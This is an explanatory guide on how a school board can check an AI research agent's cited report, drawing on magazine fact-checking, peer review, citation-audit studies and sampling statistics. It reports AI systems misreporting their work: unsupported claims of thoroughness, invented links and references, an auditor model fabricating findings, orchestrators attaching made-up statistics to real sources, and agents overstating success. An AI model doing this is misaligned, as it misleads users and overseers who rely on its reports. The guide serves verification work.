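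An agent's statement that it "read all 60 sources in full" has the same weakness as Relotius's claim to have met the militia, because both rest only on the writer's word. Moreno had to drive about 700 kilometres to find out whether the meeting had taken place, whereas an agent's user can check the software's record of the run. A list of pages written by the agent itself is no better evidence than the email on Relotius's phone.

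The commission also recommended that department heads or checkers look into complaints instead of leaving them to the author. Similarly, a user who suspects a claim is false should look at the record or the source before asking the agent to defend it.

The commission also proposed two random draws each week. One story would get an extended check, in which the checker also asks for notes, photographs, recordings and the phone numbers of the people in it. Another would get no check, so that every writer would have to work as if nobody else would catch the mistakes. The commission also wanted checkers to reject any story that arrived without marked sources. Fehrle reports that the magazine did adopt stricter documentation rules, and that these have made stories harder to fake.

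### What peer reviewers take on trust

In peer review, a journal or conference asks researchers who work on similar subjects whether a paper deserves publication. They judge whether the method suits the question, whether the conclusions follow from the results and whether the work matters. They rarely check whether the authors did what the paper describes. Smith (2006), in *Peer review*, calls it "vanishingly rare" for a reviewer to ask for the raw data, repeat the analyses and check all the references. Smith edited the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, for 13 years and became a prominent critic of peer review. The journal reserved the right to ask for raw data but did so only once or twice, because examining the data proved difficult, expensive and slow.

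So a reviewer can find a badly designed trial but will usually miss a fabricated one. Smith says that peer review sometimes detects fraud by chance, but not reliably, because it works on trust.

That trust can also depend on who the authors are. Smith describes an experiment in which two researchers took 12 published psychology papers from prestigious institutions, replaced the authors and institutions with invented ones, and resubmitted the papers to the journals that had published them. The journals recognised three of the papers and rejected eight of the other nine for poor quality. The experiment was small and had no comparison group of papers resubmitted under their original names, but it suggests that when readers trust a paper because it passed review, it may have passed partly because of a famous name. Relotius's prizes similarly added to people's trust in his work.

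### Planted errors

Reviewers also miss many errors that are visible in the manuscript. Experimenters can measure this by planting errors in a paper and counting how many the reviewers report.

Fiona Godlee and two colleagues published the first of two such experiments at the *BMJ* in 1998. They took a paper the journal was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 potential reviewers, of whom 221 responded. The median reviewer found two of the errors, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. The team also varied whether reviewers knew the authors' names and whether they had to sign their reports, but neither change affected how many errors they found. Some reviewers did not know they were in a study, and they did no better or worse than the rest.

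Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 *BMJ* reviewers on three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. The team randomly assigned the reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30% each time. Training had only a slight effect. In earlier results from the same trial, trained reviewers found about one more major error than untrained ones soon after training, but the benefit had disappeared six months later.

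Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Reviewers were particularly poor at noticing errors about the study's context. That is a bad sign for checking research reports, where a common fault is citing a sound study to support a conclusion that other work contradicts.

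These figures are for individual reviewers, and journals usually use more than one. If three reviewers work independently and each has a 30% chance of finding any given error, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The true figure is probably lower, because some errors are much easier to spot than others and all three reviewers will tend to find the same ones. The experiments also recorded only what reviewers wrote down, and a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws may see no point in listing a third.

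The 70% miss rate may not apply to a reader who looks for a particular fault, because the reviewers were giving a general opinion on a paper. In the *BMJ* trial they spent a little under two hours on it, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. But they were experts with a complete manuscript. The school board has less expertise and probably less time, so reading the report carefully and noticing nothing wrong should not reassure it much.

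### Invented references at AI conferences

Anyone can detect a reference to a paper that doesn't exist by searching for the title, even without expertise in the subject. Language models sometimes produce such references when they write or format a bibliography, and papers containing them have passed peer review at some of the leading AI conferences.

In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues reported the best-known case of invented citations passing peer review. Their company, GPTZero, ran its detection software on 4,841 papers accepted for 2025 by NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and found at least 100 invented citations. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that these appeared in 53 papers, about 1% of the total, and that three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

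GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings. Fortune (2026) reports that ICLR, another large AI conference, hired the company to check submissions after it found 50 invented citations in papers under review there. But Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), using their own tool, found the problem to be more common. *Phantom References* estimates that about one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, contains at least two references that are probably invented. Some of these papers had won awards. The researchers ignored small errors such as a wrong year but counted real papers listed with substantially wrong authors, so their figure is not directly comparable with GPTZero's.

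An invented reference does not prove that the research is bad. NeurIPS told Fortune that an author might have given a language model a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference. Some evidence suggests that review helps. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found that suspect references were more common among papers submitted to a group of language-technology conferences than among those accepted. Reviewers may have noticed the references or rejected those papers for other weaknesses.

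So many probably got through because nobody was responsible for looking up references. A program can do most of this work. Russinovich and colleagues' tool looks up each entry in several bibliographic databases, then searches the web for any it cannot find. Scanning a whole conference cost about 4 cents per paper. A school board could have all 60 citations checked this way cheaply.

A person still has to check what the program flags. In 2026, ICLR rejected papers that were confirmed to contain invented references, but it also reported a significant rate of false alarms, according to *HALLMARK* (2026). In computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that most of the suspicious references were ordinary mistakes or valid variants. Manual checks identified 30 invented references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026.

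### How the two methods compare

| | Magazine fact-checking | Peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every stated fact in principle, with weaker checks on scenes the writer witnessed | Method, reasoning and importance; individual reviewers found about 25–33% of planted errors |
| Access to materials | Annotated draft, documents, notes and the people quoted | Usually the manuscript alone |
| Independence | A separate person, but often a colleague of the writer | Outside researchers, who may be competitors |
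| Cost | Staff time on every story | About two hours per reviewer; an average of about £100 per paper at the *BMJ*, but closer to £1,000 for one that went through the whole process |
| Sanctions | Corrections, and the loss of a career for fraud | Rejection, and public disgrace for fraud |

Magazine checking is better than peer review for content claims, because the checker goes through them one at a time and can consult the sources. Peer review is better for judging whether the five studies in the phone-ban report are similar enough to average together. But Smith reports that reviewers agree on whether to publish a paper only slightly more often than they would by chance.

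Either method can also become a formality if the checker has too little time. Reporters at Der Spiegel could spend weeks on a story, while the checkers sometimes had four hours for a long one.

### What carries over to an agent

Sanctions carry over least well to AI agents. The commission expected its random checks to deter fraud because someone like Relotius would know he would eventually be caught. An agent has no career to protect, and unless its developer uses the result in training, being caught in one report won't change how it writes the next. The developer has a reputation, but it hardly depends on the school board's report. A random check can still find errors, but the board cannot count on the threat of one to make the agent more careful.

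On the other hand, checking an agent's work doesn't risk offending a colleague, so the board can question all 120 claims in its report. Checkers and editors at Der Spiegel told the commission that they did not want to mistrust their colleagues or inform on them, and it was unusual even to report a careless writer to the head of department.

A check of an agent's work can also be independent if the checker goes directly to the source. The board can open a web page itself instead of reading the passage that the agent copied from it. It can also write to the researcher behind an important study and ask whether the report describes the findings correctly. To check the recommendation, it can ask someone who knows education research to look at particular choices, such as the decision to average the five studies. A request for general comments would probably produce the kind of review that missed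 most of the planted errors.

An agent's clearest advantage over a human writer is in annotation. A reporter can take days to find and note a source for every line of a long article, while an agent can do it in minutes. The board can therefore ask the agent to give, for each of the 120 claims, the address of the source, the exact passage it relied on, and whether it opened the page or saw only a search snippet. It is better to ask before the agent starts writing, because an agent that adds notes afterwards may look for a page that fits the sentence, which may not be the page the sentence came from.

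The agent can invent these notes too, just as language models have invented references, but a specific note is much easier to disprove than a general assurance of thoroughness. If the agent quotes a passage, a program can search the page for those words. If the program finds them, a reader still has to compare the passage with the sentence in the report, because a real quotation can fail to support the claim. If the agent gives no source for a claim, the board can cut it, as a magazine editor would, unless someone finds support for it.

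## Do the cited sources support the report?

When the phone-ban report cites a source, the school board can open it and compare it with the sentence that cites it. This takes several checks, and starting with whether the link works saves time, because if it doesn't, there is no source to compare.

| Check | How to do it | Can a program do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the link work? | Request the page | Yes, except where a site blocks programs |
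| Did the source ever exist? | Look for a dead address in a web archive, or for a title in a bibliographic database | Mostly, but a gap in the archive can make a real page look invented |
| Is it about the subject of the sentence? | Read the title and the opening | An AI judge usually can |
| Does it support the sentence? | Find the passage and compare every name, number, date and condition | Yes for exact quotations; for paraphrases, an AI judge can help but makes many mistakes |
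| Is it reliable and current? | See who published it, when, and whether something newer has replaced it | Partly, with lists of trusted sites and publication dates |

### Dead links and invented links

A program can test a link by requesting the page and reading the status code the server returns. A 404 error means the server has no page at that address. The agent may have invented the address, but websites also often delete or move real pages.

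Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of past copies of web pages, to distinguish stale links from invented ones. They counted a dead link as stale, meaning that the page had existed and later disappeared, if the archive held a copy from any date, and as invented if it held none.

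They checked the links in ten systems' answers to 100 research questions. Two of the systems were deep research agents, one from OpenAI and one from Google that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other eight were models from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and Gemini 2.5 families that searched the web before answering. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links failed, and 3% to 13% apparently led to pages that never existed. If the phone-ban report had invented links at the same rate, they would make up about two to eight of its 60 links.

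Google's deep research agent had the highest rates of both. About 10% of the links from OpenAI's agent failed, but roughly two-thirds of those had once led to real pages. Every dead link from four of OpenAI's search models was missing from the archive, which suggests that the models were making up addresses instead of copying them from search results.

The archive does not hold every page, so this method counts a real page as invented if nobody saved a copy. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds for other reasons, but these missing pages push the figures up. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), which applies a similar test, treats such links as only likely inventions. Before concluding that the agent made up a source, the board should search for its title.

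Agents can also test their own links. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program for this and let three newer models, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, use it while answering 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and to under 1% for the other two. The program still could not classify 10–20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the checks but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged. The experiment did not measure whether the linked pages supported the claims, and an agent replacing a dead link might choose any live page on the subject.

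References without links still need a title search, even when they come from recent models. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that the share of responses with an invented reference ranged from 10% to 98% across models, and was 35% for the five models released in 2026. The models produced these references in a test, not in finished research reports.

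Invented references are much rarer in published papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that an audit in *The Lancet* found 4,046 likely fakes among 97.1 million references in biomedical papers, or about one in 24,000, but that the rate rose twelvefold from 2023 through 2025. The audit checked only references with a standard identifier, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), so it could have missed fakes without one.

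### The inquiry that closed in November

A sentence can be wrong even when its citation links to the right page. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI-written stock reports with those of professional analysts, gives an example. One AI report stated that in February 2024 the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), accepted commitments from Amazon about its marketplace and closed its investigation. The report cited the CMA's page on the case.

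That page, the CMA's *Investigation into Amazon's Marketplace*, passes every check except the one on the date. The link works, the page is about this investigation, and no source is more authoritative on when it ended. The page also confirms that the CMA accepted Amazon's commitments and closed the case, but it dates both events to 3 November 2023.

The agent may have taken the wrong date from another entry on the same page, although the published example doesn't confirm this. On 5 February 2024, the CMA approved the firm that would monitor whether Amazon kept its commitments. A program that searched the page for "Amazon", "commitments" and "February 2024" would find all three and could wrongly pass the sentence. To catch the error, the checker has to confirm that the page connects who acted, what they did and when in the same way as the sentence. A person could also miss the error, because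 the timetable gives the closing date as "3 November" without a year, and the full date appears only further down.

In two other examples from Haque and colleagues, the claim was true but the citation did not support it. One report correctly valued Synopsys's purchase of Ansys, another software company, at about $35 billion, but cited a press release at an address that the Wayback Machine had never recorded. Another gave the right number of Amazon shares, about 10.6 billion, but cited an article that did not mention it. So if a citation does not support a claim, the board should look for another source before it strikes out the claim.

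### How often citations fail to support the sentence

The largest gap in recent tests is between finding a relevant page and representing it correctly. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports on 130 research questions. Their software paired each sentence with its citation and downloaded the cited page. An AI judge then decided whether the page was on the subject and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The results for six of the models show the range.

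| Model | Links that work | Pages on the subject | Pages that support the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The other proprietary models were Codex, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. For all 11 models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the share of citations that supported the sentence they were attached to ranged from 39% to 77%. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, yet fewer than half of its citations supported the sentence. Three open models (OSS-120B, Llama 4 Maverick and Pixtral Large) often failed to produce a cited report at all. If the board clicks on ten links and finds ten pages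 about phones in schools, it still knows very little about whether the report describes those pages correctly.

These support rates may be too low. The judge failed a citation if the page contradicted the sentence, if the page did not mention the fact, or if the judge was unsure. When a passage had a single citation at the end, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, even if the agent had not meant it to cover them all. The team reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand.

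AI judges also make many mistakes on this task. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight of them on citations chosen to be difficult, only 18% of which supported their claims. The judges' F1 scores were 0.70 to 0.91 for deciding whether a page was relevant, but only 0.65 to 0.75 for deciding whether it supported the claim. The differences in their support scores were too small to show that any judge was better than the rest. The board can use an AI judge to find doubtful citations quickly, but someone should read the source behind any claim that the recommendation depends on.

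### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could search, with limits from 2 to 150 tool calls. As the limit rose, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17%, and Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop came between the limits of 2 and 10 calls. At every limit, more than 92% of the links worked and more than 92% of the pages were relevant.

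The researchers suspect that a model with more pages to combine loses track of which fact came from which page. The experiment's results fit that explanation but don't isolate the cause, and results from two models that differ so much don't reliably predict how a third would perform. Limiting the phone-ban agent to two searches would also be a mistake, since it would probably miss most of the research. But the board shouldn't assume that the report represents its sources more accurately because it cites 60 rather than 15.

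Facts can also get separated from their sources when several agents share the work. In many research systems, one agent searches, another takes notes, and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced sentences back through these stages in three open-source systems, using 20 questions. Of the sentences that needed a citation, 58.7% had adequate support in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit.

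Unsupported sentences had different causes in different systems. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were claims with no basis in the material the agent had received. Most of the others had a basis, but the agent had relied on uncited notes or left out a citation. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, 95% of the errors were invented claims, and the orchestrator often attached a made-up statistic to a real source that did not contain it. Hirsch and colleagues then told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Its support rate rose from 64.5% to 69.6% on 50 questions, but the standard errors were three to four points, so chance could explain some of the gain. The instruction is easy to add, so the board may as well include it in its request.

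None of these studies of citation support tested GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, and reports by those models may be better supported.

### Matching quotations word for word

A program that searches a page for a quotation should ignore differences in spacing, line breaks and quotation marks. If it finds no match, a person should check the page, because the agent may have altered or invented the quotation, or the program may have failed to extract all the text.

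An AI checker can also get quotations wrong, and the same search works on those. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model searching for passages planted in documents returned invented findings, each with a page number and a supposed extract. The findings were in exactly the format the researchers had requested, and nothing in the answer distinguished them from real ones. To guard against this, Hirsch and colleagues' software rejected any supporting passage that did not appear word for word in the source.

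Even a quotation that matches its source exactly can mislead if the rest of the page changes its meaning, so a reader should also check the surrounding text. Hirsch and colleagues used an AI judge to check whether the full document still supported each extracted snippet. The judge rejected about 4% of AI-Q's snippets and 6% of MS-Agent's.

### Is the source reliable and up to date?

A program can make a rough first check of whether sources are reliable by sorting their websites into lists. For financial research, Haque and colleagues classed the US securities regulator, Reuters, CNBC and companies' investor pages as trusted, and X, Seeking Alpha and Investing.com as not trusted. In reports modelled on those of one analyst firm, trusted sites made up 88% of the citations from OpenAI's agent (running on o3), 75% from Perplexity's (Sonar Reasoning), 61% from Gemini's (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 55%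 from Grok's (Grok 4).

Such a list covers publishers rather than individual pages, but a respected newspaper can misreport a study, and a post on X can come from the researcher who ran it. For the phone-ban report, it is more useful to check whether each citation leads to the study itself, a news story about it, or the website of a group that campaigns for or against bans. If it leads to a news story, the board should trace the claim to the study.

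The board can check that a source is current by looking for a later edition, a correction or a retraction. A page's date matters most for claims about present laws and policies. If a page has changed since the agent read it, as may happen, a copy saved during the run would show whether the agent misread the original version.

### Accurate citations in a one-sided answer

A report can cite every source correctly and still present only one side. *DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, measured citation accuracy and balance in nine public AI search and research systems as they stood in August 2025, using 303 questions, 168 of them on debated subjects.

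For each answer, the researchers built two tables with a row for every statement and a column for every source. In the citation table, *C*, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source. In the support table, *F*, a cell is 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the answer cites it there. Citation accuracy is the number of cells that are 1 in both tables divided by the number that are 1 in *C*. Dividing by the number that are 1 in *F* instead gives thoroughness, the share of the available support that the answer cites. In the paper's example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate and ten cells in *F* are 1, so its accuracy is 4/7 (57%) and its thoroughness is 4/10 (40%).

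Among the deep research modes, accuracy was 79% for GPT-5, 72% for You.com, 62% for Microsoft's Copilot and 58% for Perplexity. The paper gives two figures for Gemini, 50% in its results table and 40% in the text. You.com's separate research agent, ARI, scored 39%. An AI judged whether sources supported the claims, and on 100 checks its decisions had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of human annotators, so small differences between systems mean little.

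Narayanan Venkit and colleagues counted an answer to a debate question as one-sided if it included no statements in favor or none against. The share of one-sided answers was 55% for GPT-5's deep research mode, 63% for You.com's and Perplexity's, 80% for Gemini's and 95% for Copilot's. ARI gave no one-sided answers, despite its low citation accuracy. The slanted wording of the questions probably contributed. For example, one asked why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. GPT-5 sometimes gave one-sided answers to both the "pro" and the "con" version of the same question. The board would do better to ask whether phone bans improve results than why they do.

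### How often do human authors misquote their sources?

Researchers have been checking citations in medical papers since the 1980s, so human error rates provide a useful baseline. In this literature, a "quotation" is any statement that cites a source, even a paraphrase. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% had a major error, meaning that the source did not support the claim at all.

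One paper made a major error by citing sources that never mentioned Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, for a description of the memory of patients who have it. Another made a minor error by writing "42 patients" when its source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The wrong date for the Amazon inquiry would probably count as a minor error, since the case did end as the report described.

Ten years earlier, the same two researchers had published higher estimates of 25.4% for all errors and 11.9% for major errors, based on 28 studies (Jergas and Baethge, 2015, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*). The newer total is lower because of a change in method rather than greater care by authors. Papers often cite the same reference more than once, and the newer analysis divides the errors by the estimated number of quotations instead of the number of references. With this method,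 the original 28 studies give 17.0%, almost the same as the updated total. Baethge and Jergas found no improvement over four decades, and a journal's prestige was only weakly related to its accuracy. A separate recalculation, *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, gives 14.5%.

In tests by Onweller and colleagues, an AI judge found that between 23% and 61% of citations from proprietary models did not support the sentence they were attached to. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, which is not far from the human total, while the other models were well above it. The comparison is loose because human raters checked the medical papers, while the AI judge checked the models' citations and counted uncertain cases as failures. Still, the board should not expect perfect citations even from a human expert, and one bad citation does not discredit a report.

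### Claims without citations and sources that are wrong

Citation checks cover only the claims that have citations. In *DeepTRACE*, the deep research modes of Gemini and Perplexity averaged 0.2 citations per statement, so most of their statements had none. Suppose 60 of the phone-ban report's 120 claims have one citation each, and 48 of those citations support their claims. Then 80% of the citations are accurate, but only 40% of the claims have confirmed support. The board needs both figures, because an agent could reach 100% citation accuracy by citing one source correctly and leaving every other claim uncited.

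An uncited claim can still be true. Haque and colleagues found that professional analysts' reports often lack citations too, so they had GPT-5.2 search the web for evidence on each claim. For one firm, the model confirmed 76% of the claims, could not verify 19% and marked 5% as errors, some of which were only rounding differences or conflicts between sources. The board could use a model to check claims in the same way, starting with those that matter most to its decision.

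A source can also support a sentence that is false. Baethge and Jergas note that an author can quote an invalid study correctly. Finding more sources helps only if they are independent. If three news stories about phone bans all repeat one press release, they will agree even if the press release is wrong. To find out whether the claim is true, the board has to read the study behind the press release and compare it with other researchers' work.

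## Which claims should be spot-checked, and how many?

The school board probably can't check all 120 claims in the phone-ban report. A single hard claim can take a specialist hours, according to *DeepFact*, a study of fact-checking by researchers at Duke University, Amazon and Boston University. The board can check a sample instead and use the result to judge the rest. How much it learns depends on how many claims it checks, how it picks them, and whether the checker recognises the errors in them.

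### The chance of meeting an error

Suppose a share *p* of the claims is wrong and the board picks *n* claims at random. Each pick is correct with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* are correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The sample therefore contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 6 of the 120 claims are wrong, *p* is 5%, and the chance that 20 checks include at least one wrong claim is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This is slightly too low, because the formula allows the board to pick the same claim twice. Without repeats, each correct claim picked makes the next pick a little more likely to be wrong. The chance that all 20 picks are correct is then 114/120 × 113/119 × … × 95/101, or 33%, so the board has about a 67% chance of picking at least one wrong claim.

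| Random checks | If 1 claim is wrong | If 6 claims are wrong | If 12 claims are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 41% | 67% |
| 20 | 17% | 67% | 90% |
| 30 | 25% | 83% | 97% |
| 47 | 39% | 95% | over 99% |

Checking a random sample of claims is a good way to detect a report full of errors, but it is unlikely to find a single error. If a report makes 120 claims and its recommendation rests on one wrong figure, 20 random checks will miss that figure five times out of six.

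An error rate of 5% is realistic. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) used an AI fact-checker on 900 reports that nine research systems wrote between August and November 2025. The systems averaged 25 to 87 checkable statements per report. The fact-checker marked about 4% of the statements from Manus as wrong, 5% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6% from OpenAI's agent and 15% from Perplexity's. It could neither confirm nor refute another 14% to 29%, depending on the system. These figures are rough because the fact-checker agreed with human experts on only 73% of 80 statements. Newer systems may also do better.

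### What a clean sample rules out

If all 20 checks come back clean, the report may still contain errors. When a fraction *p* of its claims are wrong, the chance that *n* checks find no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, that value is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications. With 20 clean checks, the limit is about 3/20, or 15%.

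Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for samples of more than 30. For a sample of 20, the exact limit is about 14%, and it falls to 12.5% (15 wrong claims) because the report has only 120 claims. A board that would accept less certainty can use the exact formula, 1 − α^(1/*n*), where α is the chance of being fooled that the board will accept. As *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out, the rule of three works only for an α of 5%. With an α of 20%, 20 clean checks give a limit of about 8%.

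The 15% limit is a worst case, so the board shouldn't treat it as the expected error rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using cautious upper limits in later decisions can backfire, and recommends starting from what is already known. Suppose the board had checked 25 claims in earlier reports from the same agent and found 2 wrong. Adding the 20 new checks, which found no errors, gives 2 wrong claims in 45, or about 4%. That is a more useful estimate than 15% as long as the new report resembles the old ones.

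### Errors that the checker misses

This all assumes that the checker notices every error in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that reports no side effects to ask how many patients took part and how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same advice applies to a spot check that finds no errors. If the checker catches only a share *q* of the errors, each random check has a *pq* chance of exposing one, and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ. The board then needs about *n*/*q* checks to keep the same chance of finding at least one error.

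With a *q* of 50%, 20 checks find an error in the phone-ban report only 41% of the time. The board would need 40 checks to get back to 67%, and 94 instead of 47 to reach 95%. The limit from the rule of three also rises to 3/(*nq*), so 20 clean checks can't rule out an error rate of 30%.

A bigger sample can't fully make up for a poor checker. At a *q* of 30%, roughly the rate at which the *BMJ*'s reviewers found planted errors, someone who checked all 120 claims would still have a 12% chance of finding none of the six errors. The US audit regulator's sampling standard, PCAOB *AS 2315*, likewise distinguishes the risk of an unlucky sample from the risk that auditors overlook a misstatement in a document they have examined. The second risk remains even if they examine everything.

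### How many errors do specialists catch?

*DeepFact* measured this with hidden tests. The researchers recruited PhD students in fields such as education and public health, each with a first-author publication in the area. The students wrote questions about their specialities, and three research agents (OpenAI's, Google's and an open-source one) answered them with reports. Each student then picked one report from each agent and judged about 40 claims per report.

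Nearly a quarter of the claims were tests for which the researchers already knew the answer. Most of these were sentences from the reports that the researchers had changed to make them false. One change raised the frequency of antibiotic resistance genes from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. Another made a learner's persistence the primary factor in listening scores instead of one of several. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

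Working without help, the students judged 60.8% of the tests correctly, although they had reported high confidence. This figure measures accuracy, which differs from *q*. Of the 143 tests, 120 were false, so a student who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. A score of 60.8% means 87 correct judgements, at most 23 of them about true claims, so the students caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 false ones, or 53% to 73%.

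The students then went through the claims three more times. In each round, an AI agent gave its own verdicts with evidence, and where it disagreed with the existing answer, the student decided which side had the better case. The researchers used a stronger agent each time and didn't tell the students how good it was. Accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. At 90.9%, the students must have caught at least 107 of the 120 false claims, or 89%.

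The first of these rounds shows where the improvement came from. On 22.4% of the tests, the student was wrong at first and switched to the agent's correct verdict. On 13.3%, the student was right and kept that answer when the agent was wrong. Students gave up a correct answer for the agent's wrong one on only 2.8%. The remaining weakness was the 11.2% of tests that both the student and the agent had got wrong, none of which the students corrected.

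Judging evidence also took less time than finding it. The unaided round took 65.5% of the students' time, and the other three rounds took the rest. When the researchers recalculated accuracy as if the students had reviewed only a random three-quarters of the disagreements, it was still 89.5%.

The experiment had no group that looked at the claims again without an agent, so a second look may explain part of the gain. It was also small, probably with only about five participants, since each student chose three reports and the test set has 15. Wang and colleagues offer some separate support. An expert using GPT-5.2 re-examined 20 statements on which their fact-checker and the human experts had disagreed, and found the fact-checker right on 70%.

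The board can use the same method. The checker should first write down a verdict on each sampled claim, then ask a separate AI for evidence on both sides, and open the sources where the checker and the AI disagree. To estimate *q*, a colleague can alter ten claims in a copy of the report and count how many the checker catches, though planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Working in short sessions and taking the claims in random order also helps. In the *DeepFact* pilot, annotators' attention faded over long sessions, and they made more mistakes when the report was even slightly outside their speciality.

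### Ranking the claims

If the board checks claims at random, it spends as much time on a trivial claim as on one that decides its vote. To use limited time better, it can rank claims by the harm it can expect to avoid per minute of checking. This is the chance that a claim is wrong, multiplied by the harm if it is wrong and divided by the minutes needed to check it. The numbers in this example are invented.

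| Claim in the phone-ban report | Chance of error | Harm (0–100) | Minutes to check | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans caused the rise in results | 30% | 80 | 40 | 0.60 |
| The average effect across five studies | 15% | 100 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Results at one school in Leeds rose by 6% | 10% | 20 | 5 | 0.40 |
| The date of a government guideline | 5% | 10 | 2 | 0.25 |
| One study is the most thorough to date | 40% | 5 | 20 | 0.10 |

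The claim most likely to be wrong comes last because little depends on it and it takes a while to check. Nobody can precisely estimate how likely a claim is to be wrong, how much depends on it, or how long it will take to check, but a rough high, medium or low for each is enough to separate the top of the list from the bottom.

The ranking can place a crucial claim too low because the claim would take a long time to check. If the average effect took five hours to check, its score would fall to 0.05, and the board might vote on an unchecked figure. Auditors avoid this problem by examining some items no matter how long it takes. The PCAOB tells them to check every item for which they can't justify relying on a sample, such as one that could by itself make the accounts materially wrong, and to sample from the rest. The board should likewise check every claim that could reverse its recommendation,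 and use the ranking for the others.

*DeepFact* used a similar scheme to choose claims for its students. It graded each claim from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (removing it would break the report's main argument). In its example, 40% of the checks go to grade 5, 35% to grade 4, 20% to grade 3, 5% to grade 2 and none to grade 1. A board with 20 checks would therefore check 8 claims from grade 5, 7 from grade 4, 4 from grade 3 and 1 from grade 2. Within each grade, the researchers picked claims at random but gave extra weight to any that an automatic fact-checker had flagged as doubtful. A weight of 3 would make a flagged claim three times as likely as an unflagged one to be picked in each draw.

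### Do the usual warning signs predict errors?

Checkers often start with precise numbers, causal claims and superlatives, and *DeepFact* found or listed errors of each kind.

| Sign | Example | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Precise number | Positive emotions correlated with student engagement at 0.798, while anxiety reduced participation | The study reported 0.798 for emotions as a whole and didn't separate positive from negative |
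| Causal claim | Letting a model search for documents reduces its false statements | The evidence was only observational |
| Superlative | Reinforcement learning is the most promising approach to scheduling under uncertainty | Recent reviews of the field don't establish this |

However, the study gives no error rate for any of these types. Its examples show that such claims can be wrong, but not that they are wrong more often than plainer sentences. Numbers may also seem riskier than they are because an error in a number is easier to prove than an error in a vague sentence. In the first example, the number was correct and the mistake was in the words around it.

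Claims that the conclusion depends on should be among the first checked, mainly because of the harm they could do if wrong. They may also be more likely to be wrong, since the agents in AutoResearchEval overstated their success in most runs, but that study did not compare headline claims with minor ones. Until someone makes these comparisons, the board should treat the signs that a claim is risky as reasonable guesses.

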